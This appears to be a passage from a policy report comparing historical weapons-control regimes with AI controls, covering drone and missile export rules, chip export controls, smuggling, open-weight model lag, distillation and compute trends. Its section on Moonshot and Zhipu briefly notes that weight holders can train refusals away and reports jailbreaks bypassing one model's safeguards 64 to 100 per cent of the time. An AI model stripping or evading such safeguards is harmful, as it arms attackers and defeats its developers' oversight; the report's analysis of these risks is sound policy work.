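Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. Under its strictest rule, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They decide case by case on systems with the same range but a smaller payload. The payload threshold suited the regime's purpose, since a simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kilograms.

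Large military drones fell under the stricter rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime, even though few people wanted them for delivering nuclear weapons. The United States therefore turned down several countries that asked for armed drones. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold its own to buyers including Iraq, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. In July 2020 the American government announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour under the more lenient rule, partly because it was losing sales without preventing anyone from getting armed drones.

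Turkey had also asked for American armed drones and been refused. It developed the Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms and so avoids the strictest rule. The TB2 depended on a Canadian camera to find its targets. When Azerbaijan used the drones against Armenian forces in 2020, Canada suspended exports of the camera, and Turkey replaced it with one made by a Turkish company. More than 30 countries have since ordered the TB2.

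The small drones that now cause many of the casualties in Ukraine fall far below the thresholds. A typical attack drone, which its pilot steers through a video headset, carries one to three kilograms for 10 to 20 kilometres and costs around $500. Its frame, motors and radio come from the hobby market. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukrainian intelligence estimated that it planned to make about 2 million small attack drones in 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of these that year. Both countries aimed for more in 2026.

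Long-range drones have spread as well. Iran, another non-member, supplied Russia with the Shahed-136, which can carry a warhead of about 50 kilograms well over 1,000 kilometres. Russia now makes its own version. Ukrainian investigators who took one apart in 2022 found 52 electronic components, 40 of them apparently from 13 American companies. Most were ordinary parts that distributors sell in large numbers for other products.

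### Why China's dominance has not produced control

Small drones have a bottleneck of sorts, because Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones and most of the motors, batteries, cameras and control boards in home-built ones. Ukraine and Russia have both relied on these suppliers. But supplier concentration alone did not give the Chinese government the power to keep the war in Ukraine from becoming a drone war.

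Since September 2023, China has required export licences for certain drones and parts, including powerful engines and thermal cameras, and has banned companies from exporting any civilian drone they know is meant for military use. Both armies have still been getting Chinese parts. Attack drones and racing drones use the same motors, and a trader in a third country can buy thousands without saying where they will go. The parts also come from many Chinese companies, so officials would have to watch all of them.

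The larger obstacle is that China has had no strong reason to deny drones to everyone. The trade is profitable, Russia is a partner, and other governments' restrictions have brought Chinese manufacturers more customers. China can use its position as a supplier when it wants to. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, to punish it for a sale to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone, but the sanctions did nothing to restrain drone warfare.

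An international agreement could put more drone parts on a common control list, but the existing bodies are poorly placed to do it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the group's lists. China is not a member.

### When refusal helps and what it costs

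The number of suppliers therefore matters less than whether they want the same thing. Any country with an airline could lose a plane to a shoulder-fired missile, so Russia and the United States could both support the 2003 rules. The governments in the Australia Group shared the embarrassment of having supplied Iraq. The countries that make drones have no comparable shared interest. Agreement among suppliers also achieves little when buyers can easily make the weapon themselves, as armed groups do with landmines.

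Refusing to sell tends to work better against rebel groups than against states. A rebel group cut off from missiles has nowhere to build a seeker factory, but a state often does, and a refusal gives it a reason to pay for one. The refusal also protects the new domestic manufacturer from competition with a better foreign product. Once established, that manufacturer may start to export, and the original supplier has then gained a competitor and lost its influence over the buyer. Turkey's drone industry developed this way, and Ukraine's has begun to do the same under pressure from Chinese restrictions. In March 2025 the company Vyriy Drone delivered 1,000 attack drones that it said it had built entirely from Ukrainian parts.

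Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to ask whether restricting a technology would preserve their control of it or speed up its spread. The answer depends partly on how long the buyer would need to catch up. Turkey replaced a camera within months, whereas a country starting from nothing might need decades to make a modern missile seeker. A supplier that keeps selling can threaten to stop later, when the stakes are higher, but the threat works only if the buyer has not stockpiled enough to ignore it. A supplier that refuses early loses that threat but gains a delay, which is worth having if governments use the time to prepare a defence or negotiate a broader agreement.

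## Who supplies AI, and how fast it is copied

How well refusing to supply AI works depends on what the supplier withholds. It can work well for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only one company makes them and China has not yet managed to replace them. It hardly works for finished models, because anyone who holds one can copy it within hours.

The last column of this table gives rough estimates, based on the evidence below, of how long a capable newcomer would need to replace the existing suppliers.

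| Layer | Serious suppliers | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chips | One: ASML | More than ten years |
| Factories for the best AI chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Many years |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei in China | Several years |
| Data centres | About ten large owners, mostly American | One to three years, given chips and power |
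| Frontier laboratories | Three in front, several more within a year of them | Months |
| Trained weights | Anyone with a copy | Hours |

### From machines to laboratories

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, to produce light with a wavelength short enough to print the smallest transistors. The Netherlands has blocked ASML from selling these machines to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect China to have its own advanced machines only after 2030. That would be more than a decade after the Netherlands began blocking sales, despite heavy Chinese spending on a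 substitute.

TSMC of Taiwan makes chips for nearly all the leading designers outside China. In 2025 it earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine features in several passes with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. It still fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

Designing chips is more competitive. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of them in one quarter of 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI). But this competition gives a buyer under American export controls few new options, because Nvidia's main rivals outside China, like Nvidia, are American and rely on TSMC.

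Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia. Somala and Bye estimate that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million, and that its best chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Its total output of computing power is therefore roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, less precise arithmetic, and systems that connect 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's fastest links join 72. It also plans to stack circuits on top of one another, but its AI chips will not have stacked circuits until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind for the rest of the decade.

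The same shortage shows up in data centres. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They estimate that it has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, so the main constraint is chips.

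The differences among laboratories are much smaller. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Chinese companies follow within months, though they have far fewer chips.

### How the chip controls have worked

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Ansari quotes Belfield, who calls these controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

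The first version of the US export controls restricted chips that were both fast and had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections. The United States restricted the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

Ansari points out that the controls rely on officials to tell who uses a chip after its sale, notice when chips pass through a third country, and stop a barred company from renting chips or combining many weaker ones. The controls themselves give officials no way to do any of this.

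AI chip smuggling is hard to measure. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. TSMC also made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips because it did not realise that its customer was a front, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

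Renting chips abroad was simpler and, until recently, legal. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, estimates that China can remotely use foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's researchers rate Huawei's recent chips at half to three-quarters of an H100, so the 1.5 million that Huawei makes in 2026 equal 0.75 to 1.1 million H100s. Chinese companies were thus renting about as much computing power as Huawei produced in a year.

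That forecast came before the United States acted against renting. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026) discusses what the rule means for industry and for competition with China. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries where diversion is likely and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

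On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and had delayed the blacklisting for months. Nvidia earns money from the sales the controls are meant to prevent, so the government cannot count on it to help enforce them.

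It is too early to measure the new rule's effect on Chinese laboratories. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, presents a forecast that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine months. In both forecasts, the controls slow Chinese developers but do not stop them.

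### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Turkey's drone industry grew this way after the United States refused to sell to the country.

Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies could rent computing power from large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce its limits on renting and its ban on smuggling, and would stop licensing sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under each policy.

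| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is entirely right, strict controls make Chinese chip output grow fast and looser ones keep it growing slowly. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it would be larger under strict controls. On these figures, his argument is a reason to expect less from strict controls by 2030, but not a reason to prefer looser ones before then. Looser controls could become the better choice after 2030, because strict controls would have left China with a strong chip industry and looser ones with a weak one.

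There are also reasons to doubt that the controls drive Chinese production. China set up a national fund to build its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls. Limits on chip sales give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but limits on chipmaking machines restrict how much they can produce. An EUV machine for making chips is much harder to obtain than a new camera for a drone.

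Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking may still end before governments can make full use of it. Somala and Bye forecast that Huawei will remain well behind until 2030, but on Ansari's timetable the secure chips needed for a treaty would not be in wide use before 2032.

### How far open-weight models lag

Sending a large open-weight model over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. A company can try to keep its weights secret, but once it publishes them, nobody can recall them.

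A country's lead in chips can even help foreign models spread. American data centres run Chinese open-weight models for their customers (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that businesses across the American economy already use such models because they cost little and perform close to the frontier.

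The sooner someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, the less a closed laboratory gains by keeping its own secret. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

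Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so an average is more informative than the lag on any single date. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

These figures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or choose their methods to suit them. Raschka also notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

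The lag in cybersecurity is longer than Raschka's three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking and related skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 157 and came out in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 and came out in April. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

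Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. It had previously measured six to ten months for older open-weight models, so the gap may be closing.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps explain how companies with few chips stay close to the frontier. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to predict them, so it doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

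Distillation can be very cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from a Google model, and trained an open-weight Alibaba model on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from about 27 to 50 per cent.

Sixteen H100s is also the largest group of chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored facilities. The training used hundreds of times less compute than the smallest run that would need approval. But it worked only because Alibaba had already trained a capable model. By the usual formula, training that model's 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the treaty would forbid a run that large. A compute cap could therefore stop a state from building a strong new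 base model, but not from improving the ones already published.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had said in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. American officials say some forms could also violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

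People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese companies' progress. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, attributed Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, to good work on data, algorithms and scaling, with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

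The lag alone doesn't show whether distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress, because a company that copied frontier models and one that worked hard with fewer chips would both be a few months behind. Better evidence should come as American companies block suspicious accounts and hide more of their models' reasoning. If distillation was the main cause, the lag should then grow even for developers that keep their chips.

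### Falling compute needs

Even without copying anyone's model, a developer needs fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability, because training methods and data improve. If a run of fixed length takes N chips today and the need falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

N / rᵗ

chips of the same kind. The estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed halves about every eight months makes r about 2.8. A later study by Ho and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a rate that was higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. For a run that takes 10,000 chips today:

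| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2,500 | 630 |
| Threefold | 1,100 | 120 |
| Sixfold | 280 | 8 |

If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, the run would need fewer than 16 chips after just under six years. Newer chips are also faster, so the number of physical chips needed would drop below 16 sooner.

The trend may not extend that far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed. A developer with 120 chips might therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests. The measured rates are more reliable for a state with a few thousand chips.

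### Moonshot's restraint

The few companies that publish strong open-weight models have some power over what spreads, because others can copy a published model but cannot easily build one. Moonshot used this power in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse.

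The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. Most of the new hacking ability apparently came from the model's general skill with software, which Moonshot and its customers wanted the model to have.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, but they would have to teach the model whatever it never learned. A determined attacker could still do that with hacking manuals and a modest number of chips.

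Other suppliers did not follow the same policy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 a few weeks earlier without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards it did have between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI and the American government's own testers also rated GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. An attacker who finds Kimi too limited can download GLM-5.3 instead. Moonshot's restraint shows that a supplier can exercise some caution, but this does little to keep hacking capabilities from attackers unless other suppliers do the same.

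The number of companies that publish frontier weights could fall. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If they don't, everyone who depends on published weights would lag further behind the frontier, but existing copies would stay in circulation.

### Delay or lasting denial

Chip controls can keep a developer behind the frontier for as long as the chips remain scarce. They cannot permanently keep it from reaching a particular level of ability. Suppose that reaching today's frontier takes twelve times as much computing power as a restricted developer has. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year and the developer's own supply grows by a factor of g, it gets there after

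ln 12 / ln (r × g)

years. Epoch AI finds that yearly additions to the world's AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the developer's supply grows at that rate and r is 3, it needs 1.2 years. If export controls freeze its supply completely, so that g is 1, it needs 2.3 years. A perfect freeze would thus buy about one more year. Chinese laboratories have caught up faster than even the shorter figure, partly because they can distil American models and read published research.

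Leading developers keep improving their models in the meantime, so the restricted developer may never catch up. This matters if the danger is that a rival gets ahead. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, the restricted developer will still gain it, a year or two late.

Stopping the leading developers would not change this for long. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would last perhaps a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. To deny others an ability for longer, governments would have to restrict research and the spread of model weights as well as chips.

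Anthropic used such a delay in April 2026 by giving its Mythos Preview model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. But software companies then had to repair those weaknesses, and users had to install the repairs. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 analyzed repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the unrepaired versions. It broke into six of them, for about $1,000 each.

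## Testing the explanations on the same set of weapons

Each explanation for restraint seems convincing when applied to the weapon people usually cite for it, such as gas for fear of retaliation or landmines for stigma. A harder test is to apply all six explanations to the same weapons and see which ones distinguish the weapons that were controlled from those that were not.

### Fourteen weapons and six features

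The table below takes one attempted restraint for each weapon and rates the weapon as it stood when that restraint mattered. It includes nuclear weapons for comparison, although few states can make them. The ratings follow these rules:

- **Military value** is high if armies had nothing else that did nearly the same job. It is low if they had a good substitute or no enemy to use the weapon against.
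- **Retaliation** is "yes" if the usual victims could reply with the same weapon.
- **Stigma** is "yes" if people widely condemned the weapon itself, and not only some ways of using it.
- **Simple rule** is "yes" if the rule forbade the weapon in war altogether, and "no" if it allowed the weapon for some users, targets or purposes.
- **Verifiability** is "yes" if others could normally discover a breach with the means they had.
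- **Few suppliers** is "yes" if a few governments controlled the weapon or an essential part of it.
- **Outcome** is "mixed" if the restraint changed what some states or groups did but important ones kept or used the weapon anyway.

"Some" marks a case in between.

| Weapon and start of restraint | Military value | Retaliation | Stigma | Simple rule | Verifiability | Few suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
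| Crossbow, 1139 | High | Yes | Some | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| Guns in Japan, 1607 | Low | Yes | No | No | Some | Some | Mostly held |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Low | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly held |
| Bombing of cities, 1907 | High | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly held |
| Submarines, 1936 | High | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Failed |
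| Nuclear weapons, 1970 | High | Some | Some | Some | Some | Yes | Mixed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly held |
| Drones, 1987 | High | Yes | No | No | Some | Some | Failed |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Landmines, 1997 | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Small arms, 2001 | High | Yes | No | No | No | No | Failed |
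| Shoulder-fired missiles, 2003 | High | No | No | No | Some | Some | Mixed |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Mixed |

Military value matches the outcomes best. Restraint held or mostly held for all four weapons with low military value. Of the seven with high military value, restraint failed for five and had mixed results for two.

Having a simple rule explains the outcomes almost as well as military value does, since none of the six outright bans failed completely. But none of those six weapons had a high military value, so we cannot use the table to separate the two explanations. States may keep simple rules because they are simple, or they may agree to outright bans only on weapons they can do without. We also cannot separate the effect of stigma from that of a simple rule, because every weapon with a clear stigma also had a simple rule.

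Retaliation was possible in all five failures, so the ability to retaliate does not make a weapon controllable. It better explains why armies used the same weapon differently, as when Japan used gas against China but not against the United States. Verifiability also does little to explain which weapons were controlled, mainly because most of these restraints concern use in war, which the victims can see. It matters more for limits on making or holding weapons.

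Dependence on suppliers is the only feature that seems to have helped control weapons that states or armed groups badly wanted. The two high-value weapons with mixed results, nuclear weapons and shoulder-fired missiles, are both hard for a newcomer to make. But drones also depended on foreign parts and still spread.

Some of the ratings are open to dispute. Scharre and Lamberth would probably rate the value of gas higher. If they are right, gas is the best evidence in the table that states can give up something useful.

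### Four pairs of weapons

Comparing two similar weapons removes some of the overlap between features, though no pair differs in only one.

Gas and nuclear weapons differ most in military value, and most owners have given up their gas but kept their nuclear weapons. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas Iraq and Syria have both used gas. High military value therefore explains why states keep a weapon, but not whether they use it. The two also differ in other ways: soldiers can protect themselves from gas, people have condemned poison since ancient times, and a nuclear bomb needs material that only a few kinds of facility can produce.

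The chemical weapons ban has inspectors, while the biological weapons ban does not. Most states appear to have kept both, but the Soviet Union violated the biological ban on a huge scale. Trabucco similarly argues that the chemical convention has strong institutions, while the rule against expanding bullets is fragile because enforcement is weak. But armies have mostly kept the bullet rule for more than a century without any inspectors, probably because they had a good substitute. The comparison between chemical and biological weapons is also weaker because the Cold War ended between the two bans.

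States banned blinding lasers completely, but for submarines they only regulated how captains treated merchant crews. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. Britain proposed one in the 1920s, but France and other naval powers refused because submarines were a cheap way to counter a larger fleet. The weapon's value therefore kept states from adopting a simple rule that was available. Crootof (2015) points out that the laser ban still let armies dazzle enemy troops temporarily, so they could achieve much the same thing. Submarine attacks had no such substitute.

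Complicated rules can also work. The American and Soviet missile treaties had very detailed rules, but only two governments had to follow them, and they did so in peacetime. The landmine treaty is more complicated than it looks because its drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. For example, the ban doesn't cover anti-tank mines, even those fitted with a device that sets them off when someone tampers with them.

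Suppliers of both shoulder-fired missiles and drones could in principle have refused buyers, but only the missile makers had a shared reason to do so. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) recommends multilateral agreements when states agree on the problem, the danger is widespread and states give up little by complying. The missile rules met these conditions. But a missile seeker is also much harder to make than a small drone, and the missile rules targeted armed groups, while many drone buyers were states with factories. Willing suppliers were probably necessary for the partial success with missiles, but they might not have been enough to control drones.

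### The criteria of Watts and Crootof

Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof reached their lists by studying many of the same weapons. Watts has six criteria:

- how effective a weapon is;
- how new it is;
- how widely armies have deployed it;
- whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds;
- how much it upsets the military or social order;
- how notorious it is with the public.

The medical criterion explains a little-known success, the ban on weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect. Surgeons would have trouble finding a piece of glass in a wound, but glass disables a soldier no better than metal does.

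Crootof has eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed:

- the weapon causes needless suffering;
- it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians;
- it is ineffective;
- armies have other means of doing the same job;
- the ban is clear and narrow;
- an earlier rule already covers the weapon or a similar one;
- the public and campaigners care about it;
- enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon.

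Scharre and Lamberth read both scholars as placing effectiveness first. That fits Watts, but Crootof declines to weigh the traits against each other and calls state commitment the best indicator. But commitment is a poor explanation because it is so close to the outcome, and we still need to know why states committed. Crootof does find that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do things no other weapon could.

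Crootof gives two possible exceptions to the rule that effective weapons escape bans. One is gas, which has proved useful in many situations. The other is landmines, because in 2014 the United States promised to stop acquiring the types banned by the Mine Ban Treaty, even though it insisted they were valuable. The landmine exception has since weakened, because the United States lifted most of its limits in 2025 and several of Russia's neighbours left the treaty.

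Neither list includes retaliation, inspections or suppliers. Both scholars asked what makes states accept a legal rule about a weapon. Those three features have more to do with whether states follow such a rule, or whether outsiders can get the weapon at all.

### Morrow's study of wartime conduct

The political scientist James Morrow used a much larger set of cases to study when states obey the laws of war. His study, later published as *Order within Anarchy*, covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. It divides each war into pairs of enemies and rates how each side treated the other in nine areas, as Chilton explains in *Gaming the Laws of War*.

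Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, rated the seriousness and frequency of violations from 1 to 4 each and multiplied the two, so 1 meant no violations and 16 meant frequent and massive ones. Morrow then grouped the scores into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with direct evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent effectively none.

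Leaving aside declarations of war, which happen only once, the subjects rank as follows from best to worst average compliance:

1. chemical and biological weapons
2. armistices and ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. bombing from the air
5. protection of cultural property
6. treatment of the wounded
7. prisoners of war
8. treatment of civilians

Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders hand it out, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. Individual violations also make it hard to tell whether the enemy's government is trying to comply, so both sides may retaliate over acts that neither government ordered. The ban on gas is therefore easy to keep for a reason unrelated to how well gas works.

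The top ranking somewhat overstates compliance on gas, however, because Morrow assumed that any state could have made chemical or biological weapons, so a state that had none and used none counts as complying. Submarines and bombers also rank relatively well, which seems to contradict the table of fourteen weapons, where control of both failed. But Morrow's averages include many small wars in which one side had little ability to attack ships or cities, and the rules failed in the world wars, when the weapons mattered most.

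The study strongly supports reciprocity. In more than 90 per cent of the cases, the two enemies' levels of compliance were the same or only one step apart. Few states kept complying while their enemy committed frequent, serious violations, and most of those that did had little ability to retaliate. This is evidence that stigma alone is not enough to restrain states in war.

Morrow's results on treaties partly conflict with Scharre and Lamberth's view that legal status hardly matters. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations. On the four subjects that leave the least to individual soldiers, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of the pairs where both had ratified and 37 per cent of those where neither had. But Morrow treats bombing as having no treaty in force, so every bombing case counts as one where neither side had ratified.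 Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing different weapons.

Clear rules had less effect than Morrow expected. When both sides had ratified a treaty, they responded about equally to plain violations and disputed ones, though only ten cases were clearly in dispute. The study ends in 1991 and leaves out civil wars, which Chilton notes have become more common than wars between states. It therefore does not cover Syria's use of gas or most of the armed groups that use landmines.

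### Whether arms control works only when nobody needs it

Low military value fits the record so well that a sceptic of arms control might argue that states give up only weapons they never wanted. M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes, wrote in 1928 that weapons are restricted "in inverse proportion, more or less, to [their] effectiveness".

The strategist Colin Gray argued more broadly in *House of Cards* (1992) that enemies arm because they have hostile aims, so they will not accept limits that would frustrate those aims. Once the hostility fades, he argued, they can agree easily but have much less need to. In a foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Keith Payne recalls Gray's quip: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Dodge adds that authoritarian states ignore agreements that become inconvenient, while the United States keeps to them.

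Egel and Vaynman reply that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. They cite the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which the United States signed even though a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated an earlier treaty. This example is debatable because relations had started to improve by 1987. Gas in the Second World War is a better answer to Gray. Britain and Germany were bitter enemies, and Churchill wanted to use gas, but neither country used it on the other.

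Morrow's data only partly support Dodge's second point. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no such difference for other states. But in the later analysis, democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group, partly because of their bombing campaigns. Other states behaved somewhat better when their enemy had ratified too, which suggests that they responded to the threat of retaliation.

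Gray's argument is strongest against bans that ask rivals to give up a decisive weapon. It is weaker against supplier controls, which do not need the hostile buyer's consent. It also overlooks the benefit of banning a weapon before anyone depends on it. Without the ban on blinding lasers, soldiers might now expect to face such weapons. Nobody can prove that they would, so such successes are easy to dismiss.

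### Hindsight and the small number of cases

People also tend to judge a weapon's usefulness after they know what happened to it. For example, if the table had a row for the 1899 ban on gas shells, nobody in 1914 could have filled in its first column.

The best protection against hindsight is a case in which a weapon's value changed while the rule stayed the same. Small explosive projectiles became useful against aircraft, and armies then adopted them despite the ban of 1868. Landmines came to seem necessary to Russia's neighbours, and most of those in the treaty then left it. A forecast also protects against hindsight. Crootof predicted in 2015 that states would probably not ban autonomous weapons, because armies already used some that did things no other weapon could. Eleven years later there is still no ban, though few people expected one.

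The small number of cases is harder to overcome. Six features with three possible ratings each make 729 combinations, but the table has only 14 rows. Many different explanations would fit so few cases.

The cases also influenced one another. Old rules against poison helped produce the bans on gas and germ weapons, the ban on exploding bullets led to the one on expanding bullets, and the landmine campaign provided the model for banning cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth call this path dependence. These successes are therefore not independent evidence, and a weapon with no banned relative may be harder to control than its features suggest. Morrow's 947 cases only reduce this problem, because many come from the same two world wars.

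### Politics and the timing of agreements

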